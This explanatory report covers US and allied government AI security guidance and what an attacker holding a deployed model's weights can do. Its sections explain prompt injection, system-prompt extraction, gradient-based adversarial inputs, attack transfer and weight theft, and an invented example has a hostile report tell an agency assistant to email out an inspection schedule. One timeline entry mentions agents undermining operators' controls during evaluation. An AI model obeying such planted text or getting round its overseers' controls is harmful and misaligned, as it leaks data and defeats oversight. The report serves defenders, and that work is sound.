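# Government AI Security Guidance and the Adversary Who Knows the Deployed Model

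## The model, its weights and the agencies that issue the guidance

Government AI security guidance is advice from security and standards agencies on how to build, buy and run artificial intelligence systems so that attackers cannot steal them, corrupt them or turn them against their owners. In the United States the main publishers are the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They often publish jointly with the cyber agencies of the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Most of the advice is voluntary.

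An organization that runs an AI model can try to keep the model secret. It may also have to plan for an adversary who has a copy, either because secrecy failed or because the developer published the model for anyone to download. That adversary can develop attacks on the copy in private before using them against the deployed system. How serious the threat is depends on what exactly the adversary has and which parts of the system remain out of reach.

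### The model and the application around it

A large language model is a mathematical function. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next:

p_θ(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t)

Here x_1 to x_t are the tokens so far, and θ stands for the model's weights, the learned numbers that, with the architecture, determine how the model responds. The architecture is the fixed sequence of multiplications and additions that the computer carries out. To train the model, the developer starts with random weights, runs the model over a very large body of text, and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to make that text more probable. Later training adjusts the same weights so that the model follows instructions and refuses certain requests. The model's knowledge, skills and refusals are therefore all stored in one set of files.

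Those files are large but portable. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Although training such a model requires a data center, anyone with access to the files and some time can copy them. The copy computes the same probabilities as the original, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Whoever has both the weights and the architecture can run and study the model privately, with no account that could be suspended and no limit on the number of attempts.

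The deployed model is the version that a working system calls. Its weights normally stay fixed during use, including during conversations, and change only when someone installs a new version. Some organizations train the model further on their own data (fine-tuning) before deploying it, so their deployed model differs somewhat from the one the developer distributes.

Users rarely deal with a model on its own. They deal with an application, the ordinary software that feeds the model its input and does something with its output. A typical application has four parts besides the model:

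- a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the application places ahead of whatever the user types;
- retrieved documents, which the application looks up and pastes into the model's input;
- tools, such as a file search or a mail program, which the application runs when the model's output asks for them;
- filters, separate programs that scan inputs or outputs and block some of them.

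None of these is in the weights. Copying the weights does not give a person the system prompt, the organization's files or a password to its network. The operator can also rewrite the system prompt or withdraw a tool in an afternoon, without retraining the model.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, with little or no human direction between them. By February 2026, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, agents could work on their own for hours, write and debug code, and manage emails and calendars. An agent runs in a loop. The model produces text, some of it in the form of a command; the application recognizes the command, runs the matching tool and adds the result to the model's input; then the model produces more text. Only the application opens files or sends messages, with whatever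 access rights its operator has given it.

An invented example shows the parts working together. Suppose a government agency gives its analysts an assistant that reads outside reports, searches internal files and drafts emails. The agency bought the model from a company and built the application itself. An analyst asks for a summary of a new report on port security, with a note to colleagues. The assistant then goes through these steps:

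1. The application sends the model the system prompt and the analyst's request.
2. The model outputs a command to open the report. The application fetches it, runs a filter over the text and adds it to the input.
3. The model outputs a command to search the internal files for earlier work on the same ports. The application runs the search and adds the results.
4. The model writes the email, and the application saves it as a draft with the recipients filled in. The analyst reads it and presses send.

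Suppose that whoever wrote the report is hostile and has placed a paragraph deep in an appendix instructing any software that reads it to find the agency's inspection schedule, copy it into the email, and add another recipient whose address looks like a colleague's. This is a prompt injection, text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. It can work because the system prompt, the analyst's request and the hostile report all reach the model as one stream of tokens. Training makes the model likely to favor the operator's instructions over those in a document but doesn't guarantee it, so some wordings will get through. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, an article in a trade publication on federal contracting, lists prompt injection among the weaknesses of agents, along with data poisoning (planting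 harmful examples in training data) and unauthorized access to tools.

The attacker's practical problem is to find a wording that gets through.

### What a thief can do with the weights

Theft of a model's weights does two separate kinds of harm, and measures against one may do nothing about the other.

One consequence of stealing a model's weights is that the thief gains its capabilities, such as skill at finding flaws in software, without paying for the training. The copy comes without the developer's account checks and usage monitoring. It still refuses some requests, because that behavior is in the weights, but the thief can train it further until it stops refusing. Governments have reasons to care about this whether or not they use the model themselves. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) makes it US policy to protect "American ingenuity and intellectual property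 from exploitation and theft by adversaries". *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, as NIST's AI center was then called, addresses the misuse of capable models.

The other harm is to everyone who still runs the model, because the thief can test attacks on his copy. In the example, an attacker without the weights would have to guess at a wording for the hostile report, send it to the agency and wait, and each failure might alert someone. With the weights on his own machine, he can build a rough imitation of the assistant, try many thousands of wordings against it overnight, and publish only the report that worked, so the agency does not see most of his trial and error. He still has to guess at the system prompt and the filter, and how much the copy helps him depends on what else he knows.

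The two harms call for different remedies. No one can recall capabilities once they have leaked, and an agency that only uses the model plays no part in preventing the leak if the weights are on the vendor's servers. The agency can do a good deal about attackers using the model for practice. It can replace the model, though an attack that works on one model sometimes works on its successor. It can also build the application so that a successful injection achieves little, for instance by denying the assistant access to the inspection schedule.

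NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the web page of the institute's AI center, carries news of an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Nobody needs to steal GLM-5.2, because Z.ai deliberately made its capabilities public. But an agency that built its assistant on such a model would still face attackers who had practiced on an exact copy, and it would make little difference to the agency whether they had downloaded that copy or stolen it.

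### Who issues the guidance, and for whom

NSA is the US signals intelligence agency. It also helps protect national security systems, which are government information systems used for intelligence, military or similarly sensitive work and have their own security rules. It founded an Artificial Intelligence Security Center in September 2023. The center's first publication was a joint information sheet, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which NSA (2024) announced on 15 April 2024. NSA's partners on the sheet were CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of four allied countries: the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre.

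NSA wrote the sheet for owners of national security systems and for the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the military. It said the advice also applies to anyone who brings AI into a managed environment, especially a high-threat, high-value one. These readers deploy a system "designed and developed by an external entity", so they did not train the model. Depending on the contract, they may hold the weights on their own servers or have no access to them, but they nearly always control at least part of the application. The agency with the invented assistant is one of these readers.

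CISA, the civilian counterpart, is part of the Department of Homeland Security. It helps defend civilian federal networks and advises operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water. NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, writes technical standards and terminology that the other agencies and much of industry use. Its AI center works with developers of commercial models. NIST says the center's tasks include writing guidelines for measuring and improving security, helping with voluntary standards, establishing voluntary agreements with developers, and conducting unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. In a March briefing, NIST (2026) listed "Support the secure deployment of U.S. AI" and "Protect U.S. AI from adversaries" as separate focus areas for the center.

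Nearly all of these documents are advice. In *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, the notice that accompanied the April 2024 sheet, CISA "encourages" organizations to review the guidance and apply it where it fits. An organization can ignore the sheet without breaking any rule, unless a contract or its own policy requires it to follow the advice.

Binding duties come from other sources. CISA can issue directives that civilian federal agencies must follow, and the president can give orders to the executive branch. Executive Order 14409 gave the Committee on National Security Systems, the interagency body that sets security policy for national security systems, 30 days to prioritize the cyber defense of those systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* puts the deadline at 2 July 2026. A presidential memorandum on AI in national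 security followed the same month. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), commanders, directors and agency heads are accountable for meeting the memorandum's obligations.

These are the main documents between 2023 and late 2026:

- November 2023: *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, from the British center and CISA with partner agencies.
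- January 2024: *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, from the Australian center with partner agencies, for organizations that use AI.
- April 2024: *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. The trade publication MeriTalk picked out its advice to adopt a zero trust mindset (to assume that the network is already breached and verify every request) and to require a threat model from the system's developer.
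- January 2025: the second public draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.
- 2025: NIST AI 100-2e2025, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations that NIST (2026) includes in a list of its security work on AI.
- December 2025: joint guidance from US and allied agencies on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.
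- January 2026: a NIST workshop on the *Cyber AI Profile*, a guide to cybersecurity priorities for AI. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* was then a preliminary draft.
- June 2026: Executive Order 14409 and the national security memorandum, both addressed to federal agencies.
- October 2026: an NSA information sheet on zero trust for operational technology, which ExecutiveGov reported.
- October 2026: ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA for incidents in which agents undermine their operators' controls during training or evaluation.
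- Autumn 2026: NIST Internal Report 8621, which MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes as a plan for updating the institute's incident-response guidance.

### "AI" and "super intelligence"

The most recent US documents use a different term for AI. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States should drop the term "artificial intelligence" because the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits.

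In Donald Trump's order, "SI" covers whatever the existing federal statute covers as "artificial intelligence", according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. An "SI system" in a federal document from October 2026 may therefore be an ordinary chatbot. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The federal definition could change, since the order also calls for a proposed new legal definition within 60 days.

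The agencies that write the guidance have also been renamed. NIST's center began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the Investing News Network reported in *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center appears as the Super Intelligence Security Center in ExecutiveGov's account of the October practices. The order does not require agencies to alter historical documents, so the April 2024 sheet and the 2025 taxonomy keep their titles and wording, and old and new names will coexist for years. CAISSI's page still lists the GLM-5.2 assessment under the name CAISI.

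## What an attacker can know about a model

Whoever wrote the hostile report on port security might know only that the agency's assistant exists, or he might have its weights on his own computer. Between these extremes, he might know which company sold the model, own an older copy of it, or have guessed most of the system prompt. Researchers classify attackers by what they know because a defense that stops an ignorant attacker can fail against an informed one. For the same reason, a test report means little unless the reader can tell which kind of attacker the testers imitated.

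### White-box, gray-box and black-box attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines three levels of attacker knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings fixed before training). In a black-box attack, the attacker has minimal knowledge or none. He may be able to send the model inputs and read its outputs, as any customer can, but he knows nothing else about how the developer built it. Gray-box attacks fall in between.

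This definition of a white-box attack doesn't mention weights, but the chapter on generative AI, which includes language models, gives the white-box attacker "full knowledge of the ML system including model weights". Training data is a bigger complication. In one of the taxonomy's examples, a gray-box attacker knows "the model and its parameters" (its weights) "but not the training data". That describes almost anyone who steals or downloads a large language model, because the training text isn't in the files and developers seldom publish it. Yet for attacks that fool classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues require a white-box attacker to have full knowledge of only "the model architecture and parameters".

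So the same thief is a gray-box attacker in one passage and a white-box attacker in another. For attacks on a deployed model, it makes more sense to define white-box access as having the weights and architecture, because an attacker can use them to run the model and calculate how to change an input without the training data. An agency that reads "gray-box" in a vendor's test results should ask whether the testers had the weights.

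Vassilev and colleagues call the white-box assumptions "very strong", but they justify studying such attacks because they test a system, and any proposed defense, against the worst-case adversary. Their white-box category includes adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defenses as well as the model. They call black-box attacks "the most practical", since the attacker needs only the interface that ordinary users have.

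Some of the evidence in the taxonomy supports that view. In one case, researchers looked at 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 that attackers had disguised by cropping, masking or blurring images. These methods required no mathematics or knowledge of the detector's weights. But the attackers presumably didn't have the weights, so we can't infer from this case what they would have done with a copy. "Very strong" is also an odd description of the assumption when a developer has published the weights, because anyone can download them.

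Gray-box is a wide category, and Vassilev and colleagues point to a framework by Suciu and colleagues for dividing it up. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) takes its name from the four things the framework tracks:

- features, the parts of the input that the attacker knows the model uses;
- algorithm, what he knows about the kind of model;
- instances, how much of the training data he has;
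- leverage, which parts of the input he can actually change.

The experiments varied these one at a time. To limit feature knowledge, for example, the researchers cropped a frame of three or six pixels from the attacker's images, which removed 32 or 62 percent of the features. They also gave him a smaller network than the victim's, or 70 percent of the victim's training set. When they limited his leverage by stopping him from modifying some features, his attacks carried over to the victim's model much less often, although extra leverage above a certain threshold made no difference. Leverage is separate from knowledge, because an attacker may know exactly which change would fool a model and be unable to make it.

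### What an attacker can do

Vassilev and colleagues therefore list an attacker's capabilities separately from his knowledge, and they name four for generative AI. Query access lets the attacker send the model prompts and receive answers. The amount of access varies, since some services also return the probabilities behind each answer or let the user adjust how random the answers are. Resource control lets him change something the model will read later, such as a web page or a document. Model control lets him change the weights. Training data control lets him insert or alter some of the model's training examples.

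In the port example, the agency's analysts have query access to the assistant. The hostile author has only resource control, and only over a single document. Stealing the weights would give him unlimited query access and complete model control, but only for his own copy, which isn't connected to the agency's files.

To get the inspection schedule, the attacker has to get a wording that worked on the copy into the input of the deployed model inside the agency. He could send the report to an analyst, post it on a website from which the agency collects reports, or persuade a trusted organization to pass it on. The stolen copy doesn't let him change the deployed weights. To do that, he would have to break into the server that holds them, for instance, or publish a doctored model and hope the agency adopts it.

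When a third party plants instructions in a document, Vassilev and colleagues call the attack indirect prompt injection, and the victim is often the person using the system. In a direct attack, the attacker is the user. A disloyal analyst could type instructions without knowing anything about the weights, while a foreign intelligence service could have a perfect copy of the model but no way to give the assistant any text.

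An attacker's knowledge of the model and his ability to deliver text to it still affect each other. Practicing on a copy helps him a great deal if he can deliver only one or two documents before someone becomes suspicious, because he can do little trial and error on the real system. It helps less if he can query the deployed model thousands of times unnoticed. An agency can also restrict delivery after it has lost control of knowledge about the model. If the assistant read only documents from a few internal offices, the thief would first have to get his text into one of them. In the example, that restriction would defeat the purpose, since the analysts want the assistant to read outside reports.

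### How MITRE ATLAS classes access

MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The July 2026 release (MITRE, 2026) lists four techniques under the heading "AI Model Access". Older texts, such as Resilient Cyber's *Navigating AI Risks with ATLAS*, use "ML" where the current names use "AI".

| ATLAS technique | What the attacker has | An example with the assistant | Maturity rating |
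|---|---|---|---|
| AI Model Inference API Access | Legitimate access to the interface through which programs query the model | An account with the company that sold the agency its model | Realized |
| AI-Enabled Product or Service | Use of a product that has the model inside it | An analyst's login to the assistant | Realized |
| Physical Environment Access | Access to the place where the system collects its data | A printed notice on a dock that an inspector photographs and uploads | Demonstrated |
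| Full AI Model Access | The architecture, the parameters and the list of categories the model can output | A copy of the weights | Demonstrated |

The maturity rating describes the evidence that attackers use a technique. In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), which introduced the rating, "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. According to insidejob's *AI Model Inference API Access*, a web copy of one catalogue entry, "Realized" means someone has observed the technique in real attacks on AI systems. "Demonstrated" falls between the two.

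The ratings fit NIST's remark that black-box attacks are the most practical, because real attacks through ordinary interfaces have been documented, while the evidence for full access is weaker. But the full-access rating may understate how often attackers work from a copy. MITRE notes in the same entry that an adversary with the whole model can prepare and check his attack offline, where he is hard to detect. MITRE also rates "Acquire Public AI Artifacts", a technique that includes downloading published models, as "Realized". If the published files are those of the model in use, downloading them gives an attacker full access.

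NIST separates what an attacker knows from what an attacker can do, while MITRE's ATLAS groups some of each under one heading. "Full AI Model Access" is mainly about what the attacker knows. "Physical Environment Access" is a way to deliver an input, which someone could use without knowing anything about the model. The hostile report fits none of the four techniques under that heading. ATLAS covers it under a separate technique, prompt injection, which has an indirect form for instructions that arrive in documents or web pages. "Full AI Model Access" doesn't require the training data, which matches the narrower of NIST's two descriptions of a white-box attacker. ATLAS has no gray-box level, but it covers partial knowledge through techniques for building a stand-in for the target.

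The ATLAS entry on inference access also describes an indirect route. Many applications run on the same few large models and so share the same weaknesses. An attacker can look for those weaknesses through his own paid account, then attack an application built on the same model. If the vendor sells the assistant's model to the public, the port attacker could learn a good deal about it without touching the assistant or stealing anything. The vendor could watch him do this, however, which is one reason to prefer a copy of the model.

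### What the weights add

An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which changes to an input will move the output toward the result he wants. The method is easiest to understand with an image classifier, a model that assigns a picture to a category such as "ship" or "truck".

To the classifier a picture x is a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each color at each point. The developer measures the classifier's errors with a loss function L(θ, x, y), where θ again stands for the weights and y is the correct category. The loss is high when the classifier gives the correct category a low probability. During training, the developer takes the pictures as given and adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller. The attacker does the reverse. He leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to make the loss larger:

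maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change to the picture, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is a limit on that size, small enough that a person won't notice the change. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer t minimizes L(θ, x + δ, t) instead. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and colleagues built a training method around the attacker's maximization. It is the inner half of a larger problem, and the developer solves the outer half by looking for weights that keep the loss low even on the worst pictures the attacker can find.

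Trying every possible δ would take forever. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, written ∇ₓL, makes the search manageable. It is a list with one number for each number in the picture, giving the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that number rose slightly. Anyone with the weights and the architecture can compute the whole list at about the cost of running the model a few times. The attacker then repeats a short routine:

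1. Run the classifier on the current picture and compute the gradient.
2. Change each number in the picture slightly, in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the total change now exceeds ε, reduce it until it fits.
4. Start again with the new picture, and stop when the classifier gives the wrong answer.

This is projected gradient descent, which *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) describes as a many-step version of an older one-step method.

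An invented example shows why tiny changes are enough. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 150,000 picture values by a weight, either +0.01 or −0.01, and labels the picture "ship" if the results add up to a positive total. An attacker who knows the weights can shift every value by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction lowers the total, which falls by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 15. If he doesn't know the weights and picks each direction at random, most of his changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.04. Both pictures look the same to a person, but knowing the weights makes the change almost 400 times as effective. Real networks are far more complicated, but small coordinated changes add up in them as well.

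An attacker without the weights can still estimate the gradient by changing the picture slightly and watching the output. Changing one value at a time would take about 150,000 queries, but according to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000. Having the weights saves the attacker queries that the owner of the deployed model could have logged.

### Why text is different

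An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel value by raising it from 0.50 to 0.51. In a harmless example from *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025), researchers replaced words with synonyms to mislead models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. One model, BERT, rated "possibility of bankruptcy. lack of assurance. hapless stability." as positive with 89.7 percent confidence. Its confidence was 74.8 percent with "short" in place of "hapless" and 80.1 percent with "inadequate".

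For text, an attacker can use the gradient only to guess which replacements look promising, and has to run the model on them to see what they do. Some methods skip the gradient and search by trial and error. Unlimited attempts, the other advantage of a private copy, therefore matter more for language models than for image classifiers.

The port report must also still read like a port report, or the analyst will discard it. MITRE notes that methods that optimize the tokens directly tend to produce nonsense, which a reader or a filter might notice. Vassilev and colleagues point out that attackers can add a condition that the wording look ordinary. Each added condition rules out some wordings that would otherwise have worked.

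### Transfer

Often the attacker has only a model similar to the deployed one. He then depends on transfer, the success of an attack developed on one model against a different model. In the procedure that Vassilev and colleagues describe as typical, he trains a substitute, attacks it with full knowledge of its weights, and sends the result to the target. One explanation for transfer is that models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between categories. The taxonomy also cites research that found that success depends mainly on the target's own vulnerability and the substitute's complexity. MITRE says only that the substitute must be "close enough" to the target.

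It is hard to judge in advance whether a substitute model is close enough to the target for an attack to transfer, and the results for language models are uneven. The bankruptcy sentence and its two variants fooled BERT and ELECTRA but not DistilBERT, a smaller model that its developers had trained to imitate BERT. The researchers were looking for sentences that misled at least two of their models, so their selection, if anything, favored attacks that transfer.

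*PromptRobust* (2023) tested a larger set of language models, using altered prompts that made a model worse at ordinary tasks. Prompts that seriously damaged the performance of the model they were made for usually had little effect on another. The standard deviation of that effect tended to be larger than its average, and in one pairing the target's average performance improved slightly. But Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which strings optimized on models with available weights also worked on closed commercial systems. Those strings were meant to succeed whatever the rest of the prompt contained, which may partly explain why they transferred better.

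An attack developed on an unrelated model may therefore fail on the target. If the attacker can query the target, he can test the attack beforehand. The attacker who wrote the port report can't query the assistant, so he will learn whether the attack transferred only from whether an email arrives.

### Partial knowledge of the assistant

**The base model without the fine-tuned version.** Suppose the agency fine-tuned a published model on its own port reports and kept the result secret. An attacker with the published model has only gray-box knowledge of the deployed one, but he has a very good substitute for it, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that attacks prepared on a base model also worked on its fine-tuned versions, and that attackers without the base model struggled to produce prompts that worked reliably on them. *An Engorgio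 Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (2024) studies inputs that cause a model to produce excessively long answers. It reports that how well inputs made on an open base model worked on its fine-tuned versions depended on how similar the two models were.

Keeping only the fine-tuned weights secret therefore protects an agency less than it might expect, especially if its staff have named the base model in a conference talk. MITRE lists publications by a victim's employees as one place attackers look for such details.

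**An older version.** The attacker has the weights of last year's model, and the agency runs this year's. He has white-box access to the old model but depends on his attacks transferring to the new one. The version number is a poor guide to his chances, which depend on how the vendor made the new model. If the vendor trained the old model a little further, the two are about as close as a base model and a fine-tuned version of it. If the vendor trained a new architecture from scratch, the old weights may be no better a substitute than another company's model. An agency often doesn't know which the vendor did, but it can ask. If the agency puts off the update, the attacker has the weights of the model it is still running.

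An attacker who has the model's weights but not its system prompt has full access in MITRE's terms and meets NIST's narrower description of white-box knowledge, though he doesn't know everything about the system. The system prompt is part of the model's input, so he has to guess part of the input when he runs calculations on the model.

An attacker who doesn't know the system prompt can write many plausible ones and keep only an attack wording that works with most of them, or he can try to get the real one. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small, fixed set of requests, such as asking the model to repeat the conversation, recovered more than 60 percent of hidden prompts for certain combinations of models and datasets. This requires query access to the application, so a contractor who once had a login could have done it, but the author of the port report could not. A hidden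 system prompt is therefore some obstacle to an outsider but a weak one to anybody who has used the assistant. Replacing the prompt may not stop an attack either, because a wording that works with many prompts may also work with the new one.

**A distilled imitation.** Even if the weights never leave the vendor's servers, an attacker can collect many of the model's answers and train his own model to reproduce them. Researchers call this distillation. The corresponding technique in ATLAS is "Extract AI Model", which MITRE rates "Realized". The imitation behaves somewhat like the original but has different weights. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that exact extraction is impossible, so the attacker has full knowledge of his imitation but, at best, gray-box knowledge of the original.

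There is evidence that such an imitation can be a useful substitute. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that attacks found on a model transferred better to a target after researchers distilled the model from that target. Imitations can also pick up specific faults. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), researchers trained a small text model to write "tha" instead of "the" and then distilled other models from it. The new models made the same mistake, and made it more often when their training relied more heavily on the faulty model's outputs.

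But an imitation can also mislead the person who made it. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes a copy, trained on a medical model's answers, that kept the original's medical knowledge but not its safety behavior. An attacker who practiced on such a copy would succeed because it lacked the original's defenses, and would learn little about which attacks might work on the original.

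A vendor may be able to make its model harder to copy. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a way to alter the style of a model's outputs so that models trained on them perform worse at school mathematics, and a simple paraphrasing program didn't remove the effect. The experiment measured how capable the copy was, but a less capable copy could still share enough of the original's weaknesses to be useful for practice attacks. A mathematics test wouldn't show whether it did.

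## Model weights as a secret to be kept

An attacker who copies a model's weights gets the model itself, rather than the approximation they could train by querying it. Preventing such copying is one of the main aims of *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, NSA's joint sheet of April 2024.

The agencies wrote the sheet mainly for organizations that run someone else's model on their own premises or in a private cloud. They exclude organizations that only use an AI system another company runs. A typical reader therefore has the weights on machines it controls and could lose them.

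### The controls and what each one stops

Suppose the port agency runs its assistant on its own servers, using a model with 140 gigabytes of weights. A thief could look for the weights in the main storage, a backup, a network link between two machines, or the memory of the server that runs the model.

NSA advises the agency to limit access to the weights to a set of privileged users under two-person control and two-person integrity, the kind of rules governments apply to cryptographic keys. A second authorized person has to be present whenever someone handles the files. This stops a disloyal administrator acting alone or an outsider who has stolen one administrator's password, but not two administrators who conspire. The rules also don't fit automatic processes well, because the program that loads the model after a restart has to read the weights unattended. The agency has to protect that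 program's credentials in some other way.

The next measure is to encrypt the stored weights and keep the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them. Someone who steals a disk then gets only unreadable data. NSA extends this to archives, advising organizations to keep encrypted copies of each release and to store the keys in a different place. Encryption in transit protects the files while they move between machines. But the server has to decrypt the weights into memory to run the model, and an intruder with full control of that server can copy them from there.

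NSA tells organizations to "aggressively isolate weight storage", such as in a protected vault or a highly restricted zone, a separate part of the network with its own defenses. An attacker who got in through an analyst's email would then have at least one more barrier to cross. The running model should sit inside a hardened container or virtual machine, behind firewalls that admit only listed connections. Firewalls and network monitoring have to work fast, because copying 140 gigabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes. An alert that somebody reads the next morning comes too late to stop it.

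Some attackers can steal a model without logging in. Computers give off electromagnetic signals that vary with what they are calculating, and NIST's 2025 taxonomy cites researchers who used these signals to recover simple neural networks. Others recovered information about more complex image models with Rowhammer, an attack that reads or disturbs memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring cells. NSA advises protecting against electromagnetic emissions where feasible and switching off communication hardware the machine doesn't need. For most organizations, these attacks are much less likely than a stolen password, but the NSA sheet's readers include owners of national security systems, who have to expect attacks by foreign intelligence services.

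The last measure is NSA's advice to harden any interface that gives access to the weights. For example, NSA says programming interfaces should return only the minimal data the task requires, "to inhibit model inversion". This example is slightly odd, because model inversion, as NIST describes it, reconstructs typical examples of a model's training data and so threatens the data more than the weights. But the same restriction also makes it harder to work out the weights from a model's answers, an attack covered later in this section.

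Much of the surrounding advice has British origins. NSA presents the sheet as an expansion of the sections on secure deployment and on secure operation and maintenance in *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, a British-led document from 2023. The sheet cites the guidelines for its advice to keep archived copies of each release, use version control, require authentication on interfaces, and watch for attempts to extract data from the model. It cites the machine learning principles that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in 2022 for its advice to delete leftover models and keys beyond recovery, which leaves fewer copies to steal. For isolating weights, however, it cites a Canadian standard on network security zones, which covers networks in general.

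### Value as the reason for secrecy

The agencies don't explain why the weights matter until the end of the sheet. There, NSA writes that weights "uniquely represent the result of many costly and challenging prerequisites", which it lists as computing resources, training data that may be sensitive, and improvements to algorithms. It also calls the weights "the essence of the AI system".

The agencies never say in the sheet that a thief could use stolen weights to attack the system he took them from. They do warn in the introduction that malicious actors may try to co-opt deployed AI systems. They also recommend adversarial testing after any modification of the model, and alerts for "oracle-style" attempts, in which an attacker sends many inputs and learns from the answers. But an attacker who has the weights can query his own copy without triggering those alerts.

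An organization's reason for protecting model weights affects which files it guards. If weights deserve protection because they were expensive to produce, an agency should worry most about its largest model. It would have little reason to guard the small filter that scans incoming reports for hidden instructions, since a company could train one for very little money. But the filter's weights may be worth more than the large model's to the author of a hostile report, because with a copy he can rewrite his paragraph at home until the filter lets it through. Losing an expensive model that reads only text written by a few trusted employees would be a serious loss of capability, but practicing on a copy would gain the attacker little, since he can't deliver anything to the original.

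Another reason to keep weights secret is that they may reveal sensitive training data. NSA only hints at this when it counts the data among the things that make weights costly, but NIST cites work in which researchers reconstructed training examples of small classifiers directly from the weights. The same method may not work on a language model with 70 billion weights. Still, an agency that has fine-tuned a model on its own inspection reports has some reason to treat the new weights as about as sensitive as the reports.

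### After a theft

The sheet contains no steps for an organization whose weights have been stolen. The agencies designed its general incident measures for intrusions and tampering, and these measures are poorly suited to theft.

Suppose the port agency learns on Monday that somebody copied its weights on Friday night. NSA advises organizations to be able to block suspicious users immediately, or to disconnect all inbound connections to the AI system in a major incident. These measures could interrupt a theft in progress, although an outbound transfer started by a program inside the network might continue. They would not affect a copy made on Friday. The agency can also roll the system back to the last known good state. Rollback is the right response if an intruder has altered the model, because it removes the changes, but after a theft it only restores the same model that the thief has.

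The agency could install a different model, and NSA recommends a full evaluation of accuracy, performance and security before deploying any new version. But NSA doesn't say whether a theft should prompt such a change, whether to retest the current model on the assumption that the attacker has studied it, or whom to inform. A security officer who followed the sheet exactly would fix the vulnerability the thief used and keep running the stolen model as before.

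The omission could matter because someone who has only handled ordinary breaches may not realize that losing a model has different consequences from losing a password, which the owner can change in a minute. It is still defensible, since the sheet is eleven pages long with its references, its zero trust advice prepares organizations for breaches in general, and an organization with a good incident plan might work out the rest.

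### NIST on extraction as a step toward other attacks

NIST's taxonomy includes the connection missing from the sheet. It says that model extraction, in which an attacker queries a model to learn its architecture and weights, is "often not an end goal but a step toward other attacks". Attackers who know the weights and architecture can mount the stronger attacks typical of white-box or gray-box settings. NIST concludes that preventing extraction can reduce later attacks that depend on this knowledge. The passage concerns extraction by queries, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a thief who copies the file.

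NSA and NIST recommend the same secrecy for different reasons. NSA's sheet lists steps for operators to take, while NIST's taxonomy catalogues what attackers do. A reader who has only the sheet will know how to guard the weights but won't know that losing them weakens the system's other defenses.

NIST lists three ways to extract a model. An attacker can calculate the weights algebraically from the answers, train a model of his own on well-chosen queries, or use side channels such as the electromagnetic signals described above. The algebraic method is easy to follow for a very simple model. Suppose a spam filter scores an email on d features, such as the number of links, and reports the probability p that the email is spam:

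log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

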